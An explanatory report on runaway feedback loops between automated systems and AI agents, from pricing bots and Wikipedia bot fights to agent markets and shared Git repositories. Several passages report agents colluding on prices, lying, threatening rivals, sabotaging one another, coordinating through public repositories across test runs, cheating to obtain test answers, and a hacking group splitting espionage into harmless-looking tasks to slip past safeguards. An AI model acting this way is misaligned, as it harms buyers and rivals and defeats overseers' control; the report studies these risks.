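Similarity between agents can also undermine cooperation. Anthropic had agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered their total reward.

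Waiting a random time before retrying helps identical programs avoid colliding again, and it might help identical agents too. But a random number generator should probably set the delay, because copies that can't avoid choosing the same story title may not choose different waiting times either. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and developers, though still less than people do. Anderson argues that if one copy goes wrong in some situation, others in that situation probably will too, so the model that monitors them should come from a different family.

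### When agents settle on a price

Agents that react to one another can also reach a stable result that harms someone else. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all had the same wholesale cost and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such a game, Bertrand competition, sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price is close to cost. The agents colluded instead, and when they had a private channel, they began almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

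The agents also colluded when Anthropic removed every direct channel, by matching prices to the penny on a public listings board. Matching can replace an agreement because a seller that expects its rivals to match a price cut has little reason to make one. Suppose three sellers pay $10 for an item and charge $15, and 300 customers a round buy from the cheapest seller, splitting equally if prices tie. Each seller earns 100 × $5, or $500, a round. If one cuts its price to $14, it gets all 300 customers and earns $1,200. If the others match it in the next round, each earns $400 from then on. The cut brings in an extra $700 once and loses $100 in every later round, so the gain is gone after seven more rounds.

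Here the reaction holds prices steady, while the two booksellers' programs multiplied them without regard to profit. Price-fixing also falls outside this report's definition of a runaway loop if the sellers are pleased with the result. Buyers still pay for it, and an operator who never asked for collusion may be held responsible. In the experiment with commercial pricing rules, language models also reached higher prices than people did, which suggests the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's particular game.

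Training can make this better or worse. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, it lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending businesses. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model, Opus 4.8. Anderson sees a dilemma for developers, because an agent that gives way easily may join others in collusion, while one that holds firmly to its goal may start a turf war.

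### Collisions in real projects

Coding agents have begun to interfere with one another in ordinary work, usually through Git, the program most software projects use to record versions of their files. Before saving a version, Git collects the changed files in a list called the index. If two agents share an index, one can add a file just before the other saves, and the saved version will contain both agents' work.

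In *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, Mikhalev (2026) measured how often two programs interfere with each other when writing to one index. With a pause of 200 milliseconds, all 333 saved versions contained the other program's file. Files also disappeared 4 times in 2,000 tries, which is rare enough that a short trial could miss it. Neither problem occurred when each program had its own worktree, a separate working copy of the project.

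Developers have reported similar accidents in their own projects. In *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree*, rulestack (2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 a subagent, started by another agent to do part of a task, added 25 draft posts to a shared file, and that the parent agent then ran a Git command that erased them all. In *They share a disk*, PHP Boy Scout (2026) describes running a dozen agent sessions on one computer and losing an hour to a change that the developer hadn't written. The developer then built a check to find out which session was overwriting whose work.

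Neither account describes a loop. The damage stopped because the agent that lost its work didn't try to restore it. Both accounts are also anecdotes that developers chose to share, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

Giving agents separate copies of the code prevents them from overwriting one another's files, but they can still make incompatible changes. One agent may change how other programs must call a service while another writes code that calls it the old way. Both versions work until somebody combines them. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, notes that human developers had this problem long before AI and even before Git.

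Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. With 80 agents, the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference, and the games were poor in every case.

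Simple arrangements can prevent many collisions. On 10 November 2026, 79 subagents worked in a single copy of a project for about two hours. rulestack (2026), in *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees*, explains that two locks made them take turns at the writes that could collide. Each lock was a folder that an agent had to create before writing and delete afterward. A computer can't create a folder that already exists, so only one agent could hold each lock at a time while the others waited.

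*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a much larger group of 1,000 agents worked on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, reproducing an earlier proof in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped. Each had its own isolated machine and its own branch of the code, and they claimed tasks in a shared database so that two agents wouldn't unknowingly do the same work. Anthropic had earlier put 100 agents on one machine, and had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

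The proof was easier than the three-language test in one respect, because every agent was working toward the same result. Locks and task lists set the order in which agents work, which is enough when their tasks are compatible. In the three-language test, agents using them would still have overwritten one another's work, only in turn, until a person chose a language.

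## What structure do these loops share?

In all the confirmed loops, reactions follow a closed path back to the system where they started. In loops that escalate or repeat, the reaction that comes back is at least as strong as the one that went out. High speed, separate owners and the lack of a stopping rule also seem typical, but none is present in every case. They can make a loop bigger, longer or harder to end, but they don't create it.

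### The cases side by side

| Case | Form | What passes between the systems | What makes it grow or persist | What bounds it | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two booksellers | Escalating | Prices | Multipliers with a product above 1 | Nothing in either rule | A would-be buyer | One seller reset its price |
| Two out-of-office programs | Repeating | Emails | Every message gets a reply | Mail server capacity | University mail staff | Not reported |
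| Retries at AWS | Escalating | Requests and timeouts | Timeouts cause more attempts | Any limits on retries | Engineers | Engineers restarted machines and limited new work |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Repeating | Edits | Each restores its own format | The bots' schedules | Wikipedia editors | A programmer changed a bot |
| Waymo's honking cars | Chain reaction, possibly repeating | Movements and horns | Crowding | Number of cars nearby | Neighbours | Software updates |
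| Overture's bidders | Escalating, then starting again | Bids | Each outbids the other by a cent | Value of a click | Researchers | New auction rules |
| Spammers and filters | Adaptive race | Messages and blocks | Each change prompts another | Value of a delivered message | Both sides | Continuing |
| Crawlers and websites | Adaptive race | Requests and refusals | Demand for pages | Cost of evasion | Site operators | Continuing |
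| Rankers and generated content | Escalating | Content, rankings and clicks | The ranker trains on what it promoted | Generated share can't pass 100% | Researchers | Changes to training, in experiments |
| Two agents relaying messages | Repeating | Chat messages | Every reply includes a question | Computing budget | Researchers | Their owner or the agents (accounts differ) |
| Three agents, one program | Escalating | Changes and sabotage | Each defence looks like an attack | Access rights | Researchers | Lockout, surrender, truce or the time limit |

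The last three rows come from experiments, so researchers were watching from the start.

### A path that leads back

A feedback loop must, by definition, have a closed path. heise's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions among Waymo's parked cars, which may not have one and so may not count as loops. A closed path isn't enough to cause runaway feedback, since a thermostat and a furnace also form one without running away.

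The path can be planned. Researchers deliberately connected the two relaying agents, and Overture offered advertisers bidding software for its own auctions, so it could expect copies to bid against one another. An unplanned path mainly makes the loop harder to detect, because nobody monitors a connection they don't know about.

### Three thresholds

In an escalating loop, each round multiplies the current value by the loop gain and may also add a fixed amount. If each round adds 10 and the gain is 0.9, the value levels off at 100. With a gain of 1 it reaches 500 after 50 rounds, and with a gain of 1.1 it reaches about 11,600. The booksellers' prices grew by multiplication. Overture's bids had a gain of 1, but they still climbed because each step added a cent.

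A useful measure of a repeating loop is *R*, the average number of replies each message triggers. If *R* is below 1, one message leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) messages, counting itself, which is 5 when *R* is 0.8 and 100 when *R* is 0.99. If *R* is exactly 1, the outcome depends on whether the number of replies varies. Two programs that always send one reply never stop, but if each message is equally likely to get two replies or none, the exchange eventually dies out.

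An exchange can die out even when *R* is above 1. Suppose each message has a 60% chance of getting two replies and a 40% chance of getting none, so *R* is 1.2. The exchange dies out if the first message gets no reply, or gets two and both resulting branches die out. The probability *q* that it dies out therefore satisfies *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*², which gives *q* = 2/3. A developer who ran three trials would see all of them stop about 30% of the time, and could wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

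The counts by Geiger and Halfaker allow a rough estimate of *R* for Wikipedia's bots. Of 561,936 reverts between bots in articles, 25,528 belonged to exchanges in which the reverted bot answered once, so half of those were replies. Another 8,304 belonged to longer exchanges, and even if all of them were replies, each revert triggered at most about 0.04 replies on average. Mathbot and FrescoBot kept reverting each other because *R* was about 1 between them, so a low average across a whole population doesn't rule out a few pairs that never stop.

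Adaptive races need a different model, because each side keeps adjusting its effort. The English mathematician and physicist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) developed one for arms races between two countries:

- *x*′ = *ky* − *ax* + *g*
- *y*′ = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of arms, and *x*′ and *y*′ are the rates at which those levels change. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, while *a* and *b* measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. Constant pressures, such as old grievances, enter as *g* and *h*. (This *g* is not the loop gain.)

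If *y* stays fixed, *x* settles at (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, so each extra unit of *y* eventually adds *k*/*a* units of *x*. Each extra unit of *x* likewise adds *l*/*b* units of *y*. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies a change by *kl*/(*ab*), and the race runs away when *kl* exceeds *ab*.

For spam, *x* could be the hours a week that a spammer spends on disguising messages, and *y* the hours that a filter's developers spend on detecting them. Then *k* is high if the spammer responds to better filtering with much more work, and *a* is high if the cost of that work quickly discourages him. Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 0.5, *g* and *h* are both 2, time is in months and both sides start from zero. Each side's weekly hours are then:

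| Months | *k* and *l* are 0.4 | *k* and *l* are 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14 | 46 |
| 24 | 18 | 200 |
| 36 | 19 | 712 |

In the middle column, *kl* is 0.16 and *ab* is 0.25, so both sides level off at 20 hours a week. A race below the threshold stabilizes but doesn't end, because both sides keep spending those hours. In the right-hand column, *kl* is 0.36, and the hours grow until something outside the equations stops them, such as the value of a delivered message.

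For crawling, *k* is how strongly a crawler's operator steps up evasion when sites block more, and *a* reflects what evasion costs. Paid access or bulk downloads could lower *k* by giving the operator another way to get the pages. Puzzles for visitors raise *a*, but only slightly if a million pages cost about $14 in computing. The studies of spam and crawling don't give values for *k* or *a*, so we can't tell which side of the threshold those races are on.

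An unstable race can also run downwards, depending on where it starts, as with the overloaded server. If *k* and *l* are 0.6 but *g* and *h* are −2, because both sides would rather stop, the balance point is again 20 hours. Two sides that start with 25 hours each keep adding more, while two that start with 15 cut back to nothing.

Richardson's equations track how much effort each side makes but not what kind. In Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, the spammer alternately added and dropped the same innocent words. A race like that can continue indefinitely without either side working harder.

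### Limits and stopping rules

An outside reference, such as a production cost or a budget, limits how far a loop can escalate. Eisen noted that neither bookseller's program had a "sanity check" on its prices. Overture's bidders had a reference, the value of a click, but their bids still kept climbing to it and dropping back. Loops can therefore occur even with an outside reference, but the lack of one explains why the book's price reached millions of dollars.

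A missing stopping rule matters most in repeating loops. Such a rule would have stopped the out-of-office programs after the first exchange, and Mathbot and FrescoBot within months. But a retry storm can occur even if every program gives up after four attempts, because new requests keep arriving and each can bring up to three retries. The rule therefore has to cover the whole interaction between the programs, not just each request.

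### Mistaking a machine for a person

Some loops begin because a program treats another machine as it would a person. Out-of-office programs reply to automatic mail, and Waymo's driverless cars honked at each other, a warning meant for human drivers. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) recommend designing and training machines separately for dealing with people and for dealing with other machines. Their example is traffic jams that form when driverless cars trained on human driving fail to interact properly with one another.

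That advice would not have helped the booksellers. Profnath's rule was to slightly undercut the other seller's price, and it would have been just as sensible and just as risky if profnath had known that a program set that price. Wikipedia's bots have labelled accounts and still undid one another's edits.

In Anthropic's test with three agents and one program, one agent considered taking away the others' access but worried about harming "real colleagues", so mistaking machines for people may have restrained it. Many of the fights ended because the agents discovered that their rivals had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Recognising a machine helps only if the system then does something different, such as staying silent or asking a person to decide.

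### Cheap actions and separate owners

Loops can become very large when each action uses few of the system owner's resources and most of the burden falls on other people, as with retries, spam and careless crawling. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents made about 20,500 requests for every job the system accepted. In Richardson's terms, *a* is low when actions use few of the sender's resources, so little holds the sender back. But loops can also grow when owners pay for their actions. Overture's advertisers paid their own bids for each click, and the bids still climbed.

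These loops can also form when one organisation owns all the systems. Amazon owned every system involved in its 2025 outage, and Waymo owned all the honking cars. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers only organisations that control all their agents, but it lists conversational loops and spreading errors among the main failures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) has a chapter on agents under a single authority, which covers failures in their interactions.

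Separate ownership can make a loop harder to end, especially if the owners disagree. Mathbot, for example, kept restoring links to redirects and to pages listing several topics with the same name after other bots corrected them. Its programmer thought the links were useful and wanted the other bots to make an exception, while the other programmers wanted the lists moved out of the encyclopedia's articles. According to Geiger and Halfaker, the programmers took two months and 17,500 words of discussion to agree. By contrast, Mathbot's conflict with FrescoBot ended soon after somebody pointed it out, because nobody wanted it to continue.

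### Speed and human attention

The two Wikipedia fights show that the same kind of loop can run at very different speeds. Mathbot and FrescoBot took two and a half years to make as many reverts as AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II made on one page in four days. The slower fight probably lasted so much longer because a change every month or two attracted little attention.

Tsvetkova and colleagues found a typical response time of a month, which mostly reflects routine maintenance. When Geiger and Halfaker looked separately at the fights they had identified, the responses were concentrated between a minute and a day. Fast fights may be easier to identify, so the difference doesn't prove that real fights are usually fast.

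The harm a loop does depends on how many rounds take place before somebody intervenes. In a repeating loop, ten times as many rounds cause roughly ten times as much waste. In an escalating loop with a gain of 1.1, going from 10 rounds to 100 multiplies the disturbance by more than 5,000. Speed is therefore much more dangerous in an escalating loop. Hammond and colleagues cite mathematical models in which even a few fast parts cause sudden shifts in an otherwise slow system, though they caution that it's not always clear how closely such models match real systems.

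A loop can start even when people are watching, but it lasts longer when they are slow to notice it. In August 2009, Wikipedia's editors decided to move articles about Super Nintendo games into a category with a longer name. An administrator instructed one bot, Cydebot, to move them but forgot to change a redirect that pointed back to the old category. Another bot, RussBot, followed the redirect and moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer was watching closely and soon removed the redirect. If nobody had been watching the bot, the same mistake could have caused a loop as long as Mathbot's.

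### What the record leaves out

People report loops that are absurd, annoying or expensive, so the known cases are a poor sample. Eisen's laboratory discovered the price spiral only because somebody wanted that particular book. If the prices had risen from $35 to $50 and stopped, the spiral would not have been worth writing about. The OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Cause Noise Disturbance in San Francisco* (2024), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, notes that the honking had drawn global attention. A similar loop in an empty industrial area might not have received an entry.

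Researchers can favour good stories too. Tsvetkova and colleagues open their Wikipedia study with a 2011 conversation between two chat programs at Cornell University. Within a minute and a half, the programs were arguing about God and whether they were robots. One memorable conversation doesn't show how often chat programs quarrel.

This selection also makes it harder to work out what causes loops. Suppose 10,000 pairs of pricing programs interact, and 100 pairs have a loop gain above 1. Price limits stop 90 of these at believable prices, the other ten reach absurd prices, and people report two of the ten. Both reported pairs have separate owners, but if the other 9,998 pairs do too, separate ownership explains nothing. Both also lack sensible price limits, which explains why their prices became absurd but not why they began to rise. To find out which features matter, researchers need data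 on the pairs whose prices settled as well as those whose prices didn't.

Wikipedia comes closest to providing such a record, because it keeps every edit. In the full count, bot fights made up at most 4% of the reverts between bots, though they had seemed widespread. Private companies rarely publish anything comparable about their prices, retries or agents.

The ability to react to other agents doesn't produce a runaway loop by itself. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, built their own tools and began to specialise. With the Mythos Preview model, they found 266 flaws. Agents running the same model fought over the program that three of them had to rewrite, but the flaw-hunting agents shared a goal and could talk from the start.

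The known loops are probably more dramatic than typical ones. Others may have gone unnoticed because nobody has a reason to investigate an exchange that only wastes a little computing power.

### One kind of loop or several?

Researchers who compare these systems don't agree on how to group them. In a 2024 review, Tsvetkova and colleagues sort interactions between people and machines by social situation: competition, coordination, cooperation, contagion and collective decision-making. They put pricing programs and auction bidders under competition, driverless cars under coordination, and Wikipedia's editors under both coordination and cooperation. They leave out crawlers and recommender systems, which they treat as background infrastructure. Because they selected examples instead of searching systematically, their review can't show which situation produces the most runaway loops.

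Hammond and colleagues instead describe how a system changes over time, distinguishing feedback loops, cycles, chaos and abrupt shifts. Overture's bidders fit the descriptions of both a feedback loop and a cycle. Hammond and colleagues also classify failures by incentives, separating agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate from agents whose goals conflict. The AWS servers belong to the first group and the spammers to the second, although both send too many messages.

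*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses Fromm's four types of emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that a system shows but its parts alone don't. In one type, the parts and the whole shape each other, which fits the two booksellers and the price level they created. Another type involves many feedback loops or intelligent agents that adapt, which fits spammers and filters better.

Fromm's distinction separates loops with fixed rules from those in which the rules change. The booksellers' programs and the out-of-office programs followed the same rules throughout, so anyone who knew both programs' rules could have predicted the outcome. Knowing a spam filter's current rules doesn't let anyone predict what spam will look like next, because spammers may not have invented their next trick yet. A price cap or a reply limit can permanently stop a loop with fixed rules. In an adaptive race,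 the other side may find a way around any fixed limit, so a lasting remedy has to change what each side gains by continuing.

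## What do the cases suggest about agents dealing with agents?

The older cases suggest that AI agents will sometimes get into loops with one another, but they don't show how often. The inference depends on four claims: agents will deal with each other often, their interactions will form closed paths, the features that let earlier loops run away will be present, and people will notice late. The first claim is the weakest so far, because agents with different owners still rarely deal with each other.

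### How often agents meet

The most detailed figures come from online shopping. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that AI agents completed 197 times as many orders in the company's own network of shops around Black Friday 2026 as in the previous year's peak season. Angelo's *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (2026) reports that the security company Cheq recorded a hundredfold increase in agent traffic.

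These increases started from almost nothing. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026) puts agents' share at 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. Those shares are hard to reconcile with the article's order sizes, about $217 for agents and $98 for ordinary shoppers, which would give agents about 0.9% of the value. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US shops rose 91% in a year, but that figure counts people clicking links, which doesn't require an agent.

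A loop between agents also requires the seller to use one. If 10% of buyers and 10% of sellers use agents and they meet at random, only 1% of sales have an agent on both sides. At 50% each, the figure is 25%. Meetings between agents could therefore stay rare at first and then quickly become common. Sellers have some reason to adopt agents. Shops with their own AI shopping agents increased sales 69% faster than traditional retailers, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026), though those shops may have been growing faster anyway.

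Coding agents already work together in large numbers, like the 1,000 that produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they usually have one owner. Agents therefore interact often inside some organisations, while frequent interaction between agents with different owners is still a forecast.

### Whether the paths close

More than 80% of agents' orders still go through shops' ordinary web pages, according to Huxiu. A page with a fixed price doesn't react to the agent, so there is no loop. If the shop's software changes prices in response to what agents buy, a loop forms, even though no agents have exchanged messages. Negotiation creates a loop directly, because each offer depends on the previous one.

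Agents can also create connections that nobody planned. Anderson describes cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Unlike an out-of-office program, which can only answer email, an agent with internet access can leave a message on any site that accepts text. A list of an agent's official connections may therefore omit the one that forms a loop.

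### Markets with agents on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then agents bargained for them without human intervention. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to one he already had. Two others had a surprisingly long discussion about lending out a dog for a day before agreeing.

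A sale gave each exchange a natural end. The market was also an easy test, because the customers were colleagues with $100 each to spend. Companies competing for profit might give their agents very different instructions.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a harder market, in which up to 100 customers' agents looked for a supplier among 300 businesses' agents. When a perfect search tool gave them the three best matches, the best models came close to the best possible result for customers. With a more realistic search tool, they did worse as the list of results grew. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' gains by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, but by only 4% with GPT-4o.

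One likely reason is that agents accepted early offers without waiting to compare them. In a separate test, they chose the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. A restaurant would gain more by answering faster than by improving its food, and its rivals would have to speed up too. Bansal and colleagues warn of such a race, but it never began in their tests because the agents couldn't learn from earlier sales.

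A successor with a longer trading period, *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), ran simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents for 30 days, then put different models in charge of 20 of the agents for another week. All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, and every model made more of these double promises. Each conversation could look reasonable when read on its own.

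The closest thing to a repeating loop appeared in an auction. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each with a private price limit. Economic theory predicts six trades a round at about $2.00. Markets of GPT-5.4 agents averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades, because the agents kept improving their offers by a cent without closing the gap between bids and asking prices. A 60-cent gap takes about 60 turns to close in one-cent steps, and a round has at most 300 turns.

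The more capable model did worse. By the fifth round, the full version of GPT-5.4 achieved 67% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 91% for a smaller version. Prices in the smaller model's markets still varied about three times as much as in the human experiment.

Agents may also all pick the same partners. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets with an experiment on people, and finds that agents generally took part more often than people did but concentrated their trade on fewer sellers. A mistake by one popular seller's agent would then affect many buyers.

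The main failures in these markets were poor choices, broken promises and slow bargaining rather than escalation. That is mildly reassuring, but the simulations ran for limited periods, and most gave agents little chance to change their strategies in response to each other.

### How groups of agents could become unstable

Hammond and colleagues give adaptation a central role in explaining destabilising dynamics. They model a group of agents with equations that describe how its state changes over time. If the agents have fixed strategies, only their actions and surroundings change. If they learn, their strategies change too, and each agent's learning alters the conditions under which the others learn.

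A small adjustment can abruptly change the whole system. In one model, changing how much the learning agents experiment alters the number of stable outcomes and can greatly reduce the agents' performance. Agents can also push one another into situations that their training didn't cover. A negotiating agent that has practised against only a few styles of bargaining may be far too confident when it encounters a new one.

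Most of this evidence comes from small, abstract games with simple learning programs. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that they knew of no chaotic behaviour among the most advanced AI systems. The market experiments are therefore better evidence of what current agents do than the mathematics, which shows what could happen.

The way people choose agents creates a slower feedback loop. Developers copy agents that perform well and abandon the others, so a trait that helps an agent beat its rivals can spread even if nobody wants it. Hammond and colleagues call the forces that determine which traits survive "selection pressures". In an experiment they describe, language models played a cooperation game over several generations, and later agents inherited successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, GPT-4 groups started at around 70%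 and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%.

The second-hand markets suggest how selection could favour dishonesty. When Wang and colleagues told agents to exploit other traders, average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of items the sellers never had. If 1% of agents initially cheat and owners copy agents in proportion to their earnings, the ratio of cheats to honest agents grows by a factor of 1.65 each round, and after ten rounds about 60% of agents cheat. This assumes that cheating stays equally profitable. In a real market, buyers would learn to avoid cheats, the platform might ban them, and fewer honest traders would be left to exploit.

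### Agents that stop and agents that escalate

Unlike most older systems, language-model agents can recognise a loop. An out-of-office program can't detect that it has sent the same reply a thousand times, but an agent can read the conversation, explain to its partner that they are getting nowhere and propose that they stop. Two agents instructed to keep answering each other shut down their relay after about an hour.

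The same flexibility can make a conflict worse. When another bot undid Mathbot's edit, Mathbot made it again. An agent in that position can try another tool, disguise what it is doing or ask other agents for help. It can also mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. An agent may look for a way around a limit that would stop a fixed program.

So far, the dominant effect has depended on whether the agents were competing for something. When they weren't, they usually stopped, often sooner than their owners wanted. When they competed for control of a program or for places in a queue, they sabotaged one another or flooded the system, although fights between the newest models mostly ended in a truce. Wikipedia's bots undid each other's edits for years but never tried to lock each other out.

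Compared with fixed rules, language models seem to shorten pointless exchanges and make real conflicts more severe. The evidence for this is a handful of experiments, most of them with Claude models.

### Safe agents in unsafe groups

Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson argued that agents that are safe individually often aren't safe in groups. One of his examples is a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude carried out. Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop this because they didn't link the tasks to each other. Anderson also cites research showing that agents that each accept human correction can form a group that doesn't.

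There was no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to report or stop the others. But these agents were probably already inclined to cheat, so they weren't a fair test of whether one sensible agent in a group would raise the alarm.

These incidents are good evidence that developers need to test agents together, but few published safety reports describe such tests. The incidents are weaker evidence about runaway loops. In the espionage case, for example, people planned how to divide the work. Groups of agents also don't always gain new abilities. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, cooperating agents found about as many flaws as agents that worked separately and processed the same amount of text.

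Anderson also predicts that groups of rogue agents will tend towards ambitious goals, because an agent with a modest goal has less need to recruit others. He acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stayed focused on getting the answers to their test.

### Whether people will notice

The older cases give the most support to the idea that people detect problems late, and some agent experiments also suggest this. In Project Deal, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, a meaningful difference when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the fairest score.

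A marketplace's own statistics can be misleading too. In BazaarBench, the platform recorded a sale as complete when both agents confirmed it, whether or not the buyer had received the promised item. An operator who watched only completed sales could conclude that a market full of false promises was doing well.

On the other hand, agents leave more evidence than most older programs, though it helps only if somebody checks it in time. Their messages are in ordinary language, and another model can read them as they appear. Running an agent also costs money, so a long loop eventually shows up on a bill.

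### Are these ordinary engineering faults?

A sceptic could reply that engineers have dealt with such problems for decades, much as Marc Brooker said of retry storms, and that any careful programmer could add the limits researchers found missing from agents' code.

Reid and colleagues (2025) lend some support to this view. They judged that most of the risk to organisations came from unreliable agents rather than agents skilled at deception. They recommend familiar methods, such as simulations followed by gradual exposure to real work, but argue that checking each agent separately can't establish that a group is safe, even when one organisation controls all the agents.

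The sceptic is probably right about most repeating loops, which a limit on messages or spending is enough to stop. But a known remedy helps only if developers use it, and mail loops continued long after the email standard appeared. Familiar remedies also depend on a system behaving as it did when engineers chose the limit, which is less certain when agents can change tactics.

### Which remedies would work between strangers

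Four older remedies could help agents with different owners, but most need some cooperation:

| Remedy | Where it has helped | What strangers' agents would need |
|---|---|---|
| Marking automatic messages | Email | A shared mark and a rule for answering it |
| Hop counts | Mail servers | A count that continues from one reply to the next |
| Spending limits | Advertising | Nothing from the other side |
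| One owner for shared state | Wikidata | A record that both sides trust |

The email standard tells programs not to answer marked messages. That won't work for two agents negotiating a sale, because they have to answer each other. For them, a mark would have to mean that the recipient should limit its replies or ask its owner before going on.

Each agent can count its own replies to a partner without help. A count passed along with the conversation would also catch a loop through many agents, where no single pair exchanges many messages, but every agent along the way would have to preserve it.

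Spending limits are the easiest safeguard to adopt, and they protect the owner who sets them. They do less for everyone else, because an agent with a budget of $10 can still send huge numbers of free requests to somebody else's server.

A marketplace could prevent double promises by reserving an item as soon as the seller's agent accepts an offer. BazaarBench leaves this out because people who sell second-hand goods often arrange sales by message. A reservation also wouldn't prevent a double promise if the seller had listed the same item on another site.

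Shared marks and counts need a standard format. In the week of Black Friday 2026, only 20% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through a protocol designed for agents. Most of the rest went through web pages made for people, which have no agreed place for a mark or a count.

For the most important systems, Hammond and colleagues suggest stronger measures that regulators could require, including pausing interactions when behaviour crosses a threshold, returning agents to earlier strategies, controlling when companies update their models, and limiting how many agents interact. A stock exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it. Agents that meet by email or on ordinary websites have no such central point, so a pause would require many separate companies to act at once.
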